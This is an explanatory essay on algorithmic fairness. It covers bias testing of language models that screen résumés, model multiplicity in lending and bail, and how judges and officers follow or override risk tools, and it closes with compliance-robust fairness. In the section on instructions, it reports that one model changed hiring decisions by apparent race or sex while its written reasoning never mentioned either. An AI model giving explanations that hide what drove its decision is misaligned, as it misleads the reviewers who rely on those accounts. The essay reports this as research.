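Errors in the records can also make the trade-off between accuracy and smaller disparities look worse than it is. If some people who repaid their loans are recorded as not having repaid, a model that correctly classifies them as creditworthy will appear less accurate.

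### People whose result depends on the choice of model

Choosing among equally accurate models helps some applicants and harms others, who may reasonably ask why their loan depended on a random seed. Developers can measure how many people this affects. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small number of models is enough for a good estimate if the developer varies both the training data and the model's settings. In one test, a small set came close to the result from roughly two million models.

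In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo collected 78 models that performed within 1% of the best ones in training and had similar disparities. All 78 classified nearly 70% of the people released in 2019 the same way, and two models picked at random classified the average person the same way 91% of the time. Most of the people they classified differently were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the single retrained model, this reduced wrongful flags from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 70%. The rule suits punishment better than lending. A bank that recommended every applicant whom any of its models favoured would also approve more people who default, which would harm those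 borrowers as well as the bank.

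## Testing and correcting language models used for screening

An employer that screens applicants with a general language model cannot retrain it and pick the fairest version, because another company built it. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce plausible replies to the text it receives. The employer writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "Rate this applicant from 1 to 10", and sends it to the model with a job advert and a résumé. Some employers ask instead for a short summary, which a recruiter or a second model then reads.

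An employer that screens résumés with a language model has no training records to correct and no prediction target to replace. Any line of a résumé may reveal the applicant's group, so the employer cannot list the proxies in advance. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which tiny changes to a prompt often shifted a bias or reversed its direction. The employer therefore has to test the model with the exact prompt and documents it will receive, and test again after changing any of them.

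Fairness results from other uses are a poor substitute for testing a model in screening. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models for fairness in nine uses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 out of 1 in recruitment but 0.10 in a mental health task. A small Llama model scored 0.22 in recruitment and 0.87 in education.

### The matched-pair test

The usual test borrows a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. With a language model, it works like this:

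1. Collect job adverts and résumés like the ones the employer receives, and delete the names and other identity cues.
2. Make copies of each résumé that differ in one cue only, usually the name. Use many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest age or social class.
3. Send each copy separately, with the prompt, company description and answer format that the real tool will use.
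4. Send some copies twice without changing anything, to see how much the answers vary by themselves.
5. Repeat with other jobs and other wordings of the prompt.
6. Compare the scores and selections within each pair, and calculate the gap with a confidence interval.

For yes-or-no answers, let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named copy passes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named copy passes. Then

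gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 such pairs. For GPT-3.5, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, with a margin of 0.3. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each job advert appeared in four of them, so the researchers also calculated the interval by resampling whole adverts and got almost the same result.

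### What the newest tests found

The most recent study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026), examined pay. It turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five mostly older models then estimated a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

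Because the wording changed along with the name, the researchers measured their effects separately in an experiment with 300 résumés. The experiment covered four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table shows the effects when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns on salary | Effect of male-coded wording on salary |
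|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

A test that changed only the names would have missed the effect in the second column. Applicants and their referees choose their own wording, so this effect could matter in practice even if the employer hides every name.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models chose between equally qualified applicants. The models selected White men least often, although GPT-5's selection rates were nearly equal. The pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German, so a result for one job may not hold for another.

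Gao and colleagues found a similar preference in most newer models when they asked the models whether each applicant should advance to a phone interview. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Release | White minus Black, points (95% interval) | Men minus women, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
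| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
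| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

None of the 13 later models showed GPT-3.5's preference for White and male names on this task, but three of the four models from 2026 favoured Black and female names instead. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training against bias caused the change. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023. Nobody has yet repeated the salary test on models from 2026, so we don't know whether that gap persists.

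### Why the studies favour different groups

GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies and seems to favour women for interviews but men for pay. Much of this contradiction probably comes from the wording. When Keita and colleagues kept the wording the same, a male name slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's salary estimate, though by too little to rule out chance.

The task may also matter. A salary estimate can reproduce the pay gap in the labour market, while in the interview task the model recommends whether to advance a candidate. With the wording held constant, a male name raised DeepSeek's salary estimates, but Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women 2.1 points more often than men. This is only weak evidence that the task matters, because the two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

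By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a test in Singapore, found that results across 18 models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers took résumés without names and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Unlike names, some of these cues may look like evidence of skill, such as a robotics club, which was one of the male markers. The researchers also compared each résumé with one that lacked these details, so part of the effect could come from having any extra information at all.

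Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models whether they agreed with statements about groups of workers, rather than testing them on résumés. All ten favoured female managers and older workers. An employer can't infer from this how the same models would rate an individual woman or 60-year-old.

### Differences that an average hides

A model can give groups the same average score and still judge them by different standards. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 172,800 combinations of freelancer profiles and project descriptions. They varied each characteristic independently to estimate its weight in the model's 10-point score. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. A female or Arabic name changed the average score by at most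 0.002 points.

But the weights depended on the name. Men with Arabic names lost 0.07 points less for inexperience than men with European names, and 0.07 points more for having no reputation. These effects are tiny next to the penalties and would rarely change a decision, but because they go in opposite directions, they largely cancel in an average. Demographic characteristics mattered more when the researchers asked the model to rank profiles side by side, so an employer that uses rankings should test the model on rankings.

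Unstable answers can also cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, using names from eight combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary gave facts, and the fourth assessed the applicant's fit. The facts barely changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. For one chief executive job, Llama credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

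A second model then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. When it saw only the assessment sentence, no group did meaningfully better on average. However, the scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by at least two points in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the scoring model. When the model read the résumé itself, this happened in 5% to 8% of cases. This variation could determine whether an applicant near the cut-off is accepted or rejected, and a comparison of group averages would not show it.

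Most of the assessments that were unstable when the name changed also varied when the name stayed the same. Running each application twice would therefore flag about three quarters of the résumés whose assessments are most sensitive to names, without any group data. The employer could send those résumés to a person. It could also ask the model for only a factual summary, which removes the part of the assessment that varied most.

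### Removing identity cues

Deleting names is easy and stops a model from reacting to them directly, but other details can still reveal ethnicity and sex. In the Singapore test, Tan and colleagues found that models could identify both from résumés without names, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and equals 1 for perfect identification. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed sex.

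The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés would usually be harder to classify. The employer can still delete hobbies and volunteering, and languages if the job does not need them, but it can't sensibly delete everything. Many employers, for example, will want to know where an applicant studied. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names and added membership of an alumni network. The models then favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White ones.

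### Instructions and scoring rubrics

Instructions against bias that work well in simple tests work much less well in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. When they added these instructions to a plain prompt, the racial gap in interview recommendations stayed below about 2 points. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gap rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all in favour of Black applicants. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

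Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons can even widen disparities. The explanations also don't help a recruiter notice the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

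Describing the model as a fair-minded expert is no more reliable. Keita and colleagues also ran their salary test with a prompt describing a senior specialist who had fairness training and used standard pay frameworks. The salary gap between men and women was smaller than with the ordinary recruiter prompt in three models and larger in two, and it always favoured men.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models a scoring rubric with six criteria, such as relevant experience and seniority, and told them in capital letters not to judge protected attributes. On real résumés with personal details removed, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was still selected at only 64% to 81% of the highest group's rate. The researchers did not test a prompt without the rubric, so the results don't show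 whether the rubric helped.

A stricter version might work better, in which the model extracts facts, such as years of experience, and the employer calculates the score from them with a fixed formula. The same weights would then apply to everyone, unlike in the freelancer study, and there would be no assessment sentence to vary with the name. None of these studies tested this design, and errors in extracting the facts could still differ between groups.

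### Editing the model's internal representations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it passes through many layers of calculation. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by changing these numbers while the model was running. At each layer, they compared the average numbers for texts about White and Black people. The difference gives a direction *u*, scaled to length 1, along which the two groups separate. For every list of numbers *v*, they then calculated

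*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*

where *v* · *u* is the position of *v* along the direction and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 4 and 2, every text moves to 3 along that direction, and its other information stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex.

They tested the method on four open models, using real résumés and realistic company details. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points. They found the directions using simple artificial examples that stated or implied people's race and sex, yet the method also reduced the bias linked to colleges. The evidence for this method is much stronger than the evidence for any instruction.

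The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Two models lost less than half a point, while two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers did not check whether the edited models still picked the best applicants. They covered only race (Black and White people) and gender (men and women), so age and disability would need their own directions and tests. To use the method, an employer also needs access to the model's internals, which it does not have when it sends prompts to a commercial service.

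### Replacing the model with a purpose-built scorer

The employer can instead use a model trained specifically to match people with jobs. Anzenberg and colleagues compared their company's product, Match Score, with the nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The accuracy column gives the chance that a model ranks a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The other columns give the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's.

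| Model | Accuracy | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Match Score did best on accuracy and on fairness by race, though not by sex. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score, so the comparison deserves some caution. They counted a candidate as successful if the candidate reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so predictions that repeat any bias in those decisions count as correct. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made the decisions, its accuracy would also be overstated. The language models were not trained on hiring data, and all of them are now old.

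The result is still a good reason to consider a purpose-built scorer, whose developer can correct the target, the records and the training.

### From matched résumés to real applicants

A model that gives every applicant the same score would pass a matched-pair test, because the test measures only whether identity cues change the score. The employer must check separately whether the scores reflect applicants' qualifications.

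Castleman and colleagues tested language models on pairs of résumés in which one was clearly better. To make each pair, they took a résumé that met a job's requirements and either removed one to three of the required qualifications or added one to three of the preferred ones. The model being tested could choose either résumé or neither. The résumés were written by two different language models.

| Model | Chose the better résumé, one qualification apart | Chose the better résumé, three qualifications apart |
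|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B had no detectable racial gap, but it failed to pick the better résumé at least half the time when the two differed by only one qualification. In nearly all of these failures, it chose neither. On real résumés from an online forum, the success rates of the nine models tested were 9 percentage points lower on average. Even a perfect result would show that a model can read qualifications, not that those qualifications predict good work. To test that, an employer needs data on how the people it hired performed.

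A tool that treats matched résumés equally can also produce unequal results for real groups. If the tool in the lending example ignored group membership and everything the test changes along with it, it would pass with a gap of zero. It would still recommend 60% of group A and 30% of group B, because the groups' financial records differ.

Job applicants' résumés also differ between groups in universities, career breaks and previous employers. In Anzenberg and colleagues' data, GPT-4o saw no names but selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in how well people fitted the jobs, and some may reflect criteria that disadvantage a group without predicting good work. A matched-pair test cannot separate the two because it removes the differences that the employer would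 need to examine.

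## What happens when people use the tool

Even when a model scores résumés fairly, a recruiter decides whom to interview. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law rely on human decision makers to catch a tool's mistakes, while the supplier of a fair tool relies on them to follow its recommendations. The evidence gives only limited support for expecting them to do either. People may copy advice whether or not it is fair, override it more often for one group than for another, or give risk more weight because they can now see a score for it.

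### Three responses in the lending example

If loan officers follow the tool every time, the bank's approvals have the same gaps as the tool's recommendations, such as the original tool's 20-point gap in true positive rates.

If people override the tool more often for one group than for another, they can create a gap that the tool didn't have. Suppose the bank uses the version with group thresholds, which has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. If officers then reject 5% of the recommended applicants from group A and 15% of those from group B, regardless of who would repay, the true positive rates fall to 76% and 68%.

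Showing officers a score can widen a gap even if they treat everyone with the same score alike. Suppose that without scores, officers judge risk roughly and also consider other things, such as how long someone has been a customer. The bank then shows them the original tool's three scores, and they start to rely more on risk.

| Score | Share approved when officers don't see it | Share approved when they do |
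|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% |

The next table shows the results for the 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Scores hidden (A, B) | Scores shown (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56%, 43% | 59%, 32% |
| True positive rate | 63%, 55% | 75%, 57.5% |
| Borrowers who default | 180, 210 | 140, 90 |

The officers now make better loans. Defaults fall from 390 to 230 and repaid loans rise from 600 to 680. But the gap in approval rates widens from 13 points to 27, because most applicants with the lowest score belong to group B.

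### Copying fair and unfair advice

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, reports an experiment in which human resources and banking staff from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the system when it was not programmed for fairness as when it was. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of the participants' own biases. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

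In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people similarly copied a language model's bias when making their own decisions. Outside the laboratory, doctors corrected only a small part of the bias in the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

People who read one file at a time have little chance of noticing an unfair pattern. In the lending example, the advice looks equally reliable for both groups, and officers never find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

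These findings are a strong reason not to rely on a human reviewer as the main safeguard. They are also a reason to care whether the tool is fair by default, since people who follow fair and unfair advice equally often will make fairer decisions with a fairer tool.

### Overriding advice unevenly

Judges copy much less, and in Kentucky some followed a recommendation while others didn't. The state's tool adds up points for 12 questions about matters such as pending charges and missed court dates. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), judges saw only whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the calculation of risk unchanged but recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who could then go home without paying. Until then, judges had done this for only 32% of such defendants.

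*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses about 142,000 cases to compare the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This removes any trend that affected everyone. The recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and White defendants with low or moderate scores about equally.

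If judges had followed the recommendations exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail, because more Black defendants had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants changed their decisions less. The response was about 4 points smaller for each 10-point increase in that share.

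A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Suppose a rural judge raises their rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for everyone, and an urban judge raises theirs by 5. If the rural judge hears 90% of the White defendants' cases and 40% of the Black defendants' cases, the overall rate rises by 18.5 points for White defendants and 11 for Black defendants. A bank could have the same problem if its branches serve different groups and some branches trust the tool more than others.

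Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame falls on the legislature that recommended release. Judges in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection. This explanation fits the pattern, but the court records do not show what judges were thinking.

People can also change a recommendation before it reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there may formally override a recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many pretrial workers described informal ways of changing the tool's inputs or outputs.

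For example, the tool counts people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are a primary caregiver. One officer counted any work that filled 20 hours, whether or not the person had tax records to prove it. Another officer might decide differently, so defendants in the same situation could get different scores. Some defendants got no score, and officers suspected that jail staff had falsely reported that these defendants declined the interview. Comparing the tool's recommendations with final decisions would not reveal any of this.

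### Giving risk more weight

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to use risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The tool recommended alternatives to jail or prison for people with low scores, but judges could disregard the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores were just above or below the cut-off, who differed little except in the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

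The state had hoped to reduce its jail and prison population, but overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Judges apparently became harsher towards people who did not receive the recommendation, although the tool did not recommend harsher punishment for them. A loan officer could likewise treat "not recommended" as a reason to refuse someone they would otherwise have approved.

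A score can change how much weight judges give to risk, and the clearest example is age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how the position of defendants under 23 changed relative to that of older defendants.

| Relative change for defendants under 23 | Actual decisions | If judges had followed every recommendation |
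|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The risk score harmed young defendants, but judges prevented much of the harm by overriding it. A developer who compared these overrides with reoffending rates would have counted many of them as mistakes, even though the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a 20-year-old deserved less blame.

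Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out an increase of about 12% in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did increase in the courts where judges responded most to low-risk recommendations, partly because Black defendants had higher risk scores. Judges in these courts also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

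There was no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override might be worthwhile if the judge has information the tool lacks. This is hard to test because a judge may also override a tool just to be stricter or more lenient. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) solved this problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

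Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. The researchers take the 80% with the lowest risk scores and estimate what share of them would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. They compare this rate with the rate among the people the judge released. If the judge's rate is higher, the overrides made the decisions less accurate.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers measured how misconduct rose with leniency among defendants with similar scores, then extended that pattern to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released all of them.

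NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) covers pretrial decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

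Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

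| | Judges who did better than the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factors to which they gave more importance in a survey | Mental health, substance abuse, ability to pay | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions they set more often | Treatment or counselling | Money bail |
| Reaction after a case in which an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime | No lasting change | Released fewer people, by up to about 12 points |

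Judges who did worse also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of misconduct. The pattern of poor overrides was similar for defendants of different races.

The study included only 62 judges, so about six of them did better than the algorithm. This is enough to show that skilled overriding is possible, but the evidence for what explains it is only suggestive. The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. So an employer could not easily pick good reviewers from their CVs and would have to track how each reviewer's overrides turned out.

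Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result in hiring, where managers who often overrode a tool's advice made worse hires. Letting reviewers override a tool therefore does not ensure that their overrides will be good.

### When overrides reduce a disparity

Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania use a risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A study there found that racial disparity was lower when workers overrode the tool than it would have been had they followed it. Riley contrasts such findings with the court evidence and also cites research in which caseworkers' overrides improved accuracy.

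One possible explanation is the size of the disparity in the recommendations. Workers can reduce a gap only if the tool's recommendations contain one, and Kentucky's implied a gap of just 3.3 points. How the work is organised may also matter. The gap in Kentucky judges' decisions came mostly from differences between judges who served different populations. If child welfare workers in one agency handle reports about all groups, differences in how much they trust the tool are less likely to favour one group.

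The workers may also have better information about the tool's errors. Suppose the records overstate the risk for Black families because poorer families have more contact with public agencies. A worker who learns from a caller that nothing serious has happened can correct a false alarm, and most of these corrections will benefit Black families. Kentucky's judges had a different incentive, since voters could blame them for releasing someone who then committed a crime. These explanations are plausible, but courts and child welfare agencies differ in many other ways.

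Recruiting offers another encouraging case. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, which the Danish research group NERDS summarises, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied gender bias on a real recruitment platform. They compared lists of candidates from recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, from an algorithm that matched candidates with jobs, and from the two combined.

The recruiters' lists were fairer than the algorithm's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Recruiters who first looked at the algorithm's recommended candidates and then searched for more went on to view, click on and contact the fairest set of people.

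Recruiters who search independently can find people the algorithm missed, unlike loan officers who only approve or reject the applicants a tool recommends. The comparison covers only gender, and recruiters who took the time to both search and use the algorithm may have differed from the others in ways that also affected fairness.

### How large the effects are

The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The best evidence is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment with 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. This was also true within each sex and racial group.

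A trial of this size could have missed a small effect. If the cases were split evenly between the two arms and the outcome occurred in 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference between the arms would be about 4 percentage points, and wider within each racial group.

Other studies point to larger effects but are less reliable. An analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools, which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but it was also limited by a shortage of good studies.

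In Kentucky, a large change in one decision had a small effect on the final outcome. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), if judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Many judges ignored the recommendation, and some of the people who benefited from it would probably have paid their bail and been released anyway.

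An average effect can also be small because larger changes cancel out, as in Virginia, where some people received shorter sentences and others longer ones. The review is therefore good evidence that these tools have not transformed the courts, but weaker evidence that they are harmless to every group.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. This seems to conflict with the Commission's experiment, but judges have more independence than bank employees and know more about each case. In one laboratory study they describe, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. How often people follow a tool's advice probably depends on their job and on what else they know, so a bank should not assume that its officers will behave like judges.

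### Whether a model can be fair at all

If people change a tool's effects this much, testing the tool by itself may seem pointless. Narayanan (2025) argues something close to this in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A category error is attributing a property to something that cannot have it, such as colour to a number. Narayanan argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision system, which includes the organisation, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them, and that a model's statistical properties are only tenuously connected to what happens to those people.

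His main evidence is that officials decide how a score affects people. He cites differences between counties in Kentucky, leniency towards young people in Virginia, and the few judges who did better than the algorithm. A supplier who measured only the recommendations would not have predicted any of these results.

Narayanan also argues that fairness tests distract from more basic problems. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that scored people at random would have no group disparities, but would still waste applicants' time and reject them for no reason.

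In other cases the main injustice is that people cannot challenge a decision. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud. Equal error rates would not have helped a family that could not appeal a false accusation. Narayanan still thinks fairness measures are useful for detecting problems, but not as constraints that a model must satisfy.

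A tool's recommendations change decisions, even though they don't determine them. In a revised study, Albright (2025) separated the effect of Kentucky's recommendations from that of the risk levels. Before the law, judges had considered these levels in only about 80% of cases, so part of the change might have come from judges paying more attention to them. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone still made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. The Commission's experiment also showed that recommendations affect decisions, because fairer advice led to less gender bias.

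How much a fairer tool helps depends on how people use it. Suppose loan officers follow a share *c* of the recommendations, chosen without regard to group or creditworthiness, and decide the other cases as they would have without the tool. Then, for true positive rates,

final gap = *c* × tool's gap + (1 − *c*) × officers' own gap

If *c* is 70% and the officers' own gap is 15 points, reducing the tool's gap from 20 points to 5 reduces the final gap from 18.5 points to 8. This is a large improvement, but the final gap still exceeds a 5-point tolerance that the tool meets on its own.

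Kentucky does not fit this formula. Its final gap of 9.3 points was larger than both the 3.3-point gap in the recommendations and the small gap in judges' earlier decisions, because judges who mostly saw White defendants followed the recommendations more often. Even recommendations with no racial gap could have produced unequal decisions there. Narayanan is right that a fair model does not guarantee fair outcomes, but his evidence does not show that making a model fairer has little effect. The reply does not answer his points about validity and appeals, so a supplier still has to show that its tool predicts something useful, and the organisation that uses it still has to let people challenge the result.

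## Designing recommendations that people may follow or reject

A supplier cannot know in advance which recommendations loan officers will follow, but it can choose recommendations that do not widen the existing gap between groups in the officers' decisions, no matter which recommendations they follow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this property compliance-robust fairness and work out which tools have it.

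### Recommendations that cannot widen a gap

Let *x* stand for everything recorded about an applicant apart from their group *g*.

- *π*<sub>H</sub>(*x*, *g*), the human's own policy, is the share of such applicants whom officers approve without a tool.
- *π*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, *g*), the algorithm's policy, is the share whom the tool recommends.
- *c*(*x*, *g*), the compliance function, is 1 if officers follow the tool for such applicants and 0 if they decide as before.

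The final approval rate is *π*<sub>A</sub> where *c* = 1 and *π*<sub>H</sub> where *c* = 0. Averaging it over a group's repayers gives the group's true positive rate, and the gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. A tool is compliance-robustly fair if no compliance function produces a larger gap than the officers had without the tool. No tool can guarantee a smaller gap, because the gap stays the same if the officers ignore the tool.

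Suppose that without a tool, officers approve 70% of repayers in group A and 50% in group B, and applicants differ only in their group. The table shows the final true positive rates with each of three tools.

| Tool's true positive rates (A, B) | Officers follow it for everyone | Only for group A | Only for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 80%, 80%: gap 0 | 80%, 50%: gap 30 | 70%, 80%: gap 10 |
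| 80%, 60% | 80%, 60%: gap 20 | 80%, 50%: gap 30 | 70%, 60%: gap 10 |
| 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%: gap 0 | 60%, 50%: gap 10 | 70%, 60%: gap 10 |

The tool that recommends approving 80% of repayers in both groups is fair in isolation, meaning that its recommendations have no gap. But if officers follow it only for group A, the gap in their decisions grows from 20 points to 30. The tool that recommends approving 60% of repayers in both groups cannot widen the gap, but officers who follow it for group A will approve 360 of that group's 600 repayers instead of 420.

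Ge and colleagues prove that, if officers alone favour group A, a tool is compliance-robustly fair if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The tool's own gap is no larger than the officers' gap.
2. *π*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, B) ≥ *π*<sub>H</sub>(*x*, B) for every *x*, so the tool never recommends people in group B less often than officers approve them.
3. *π*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, A) ≤ *π*<sub>H</sub>(*x*, A) for every *x*, so the tool never recommends people in group A more often than officers approve them.

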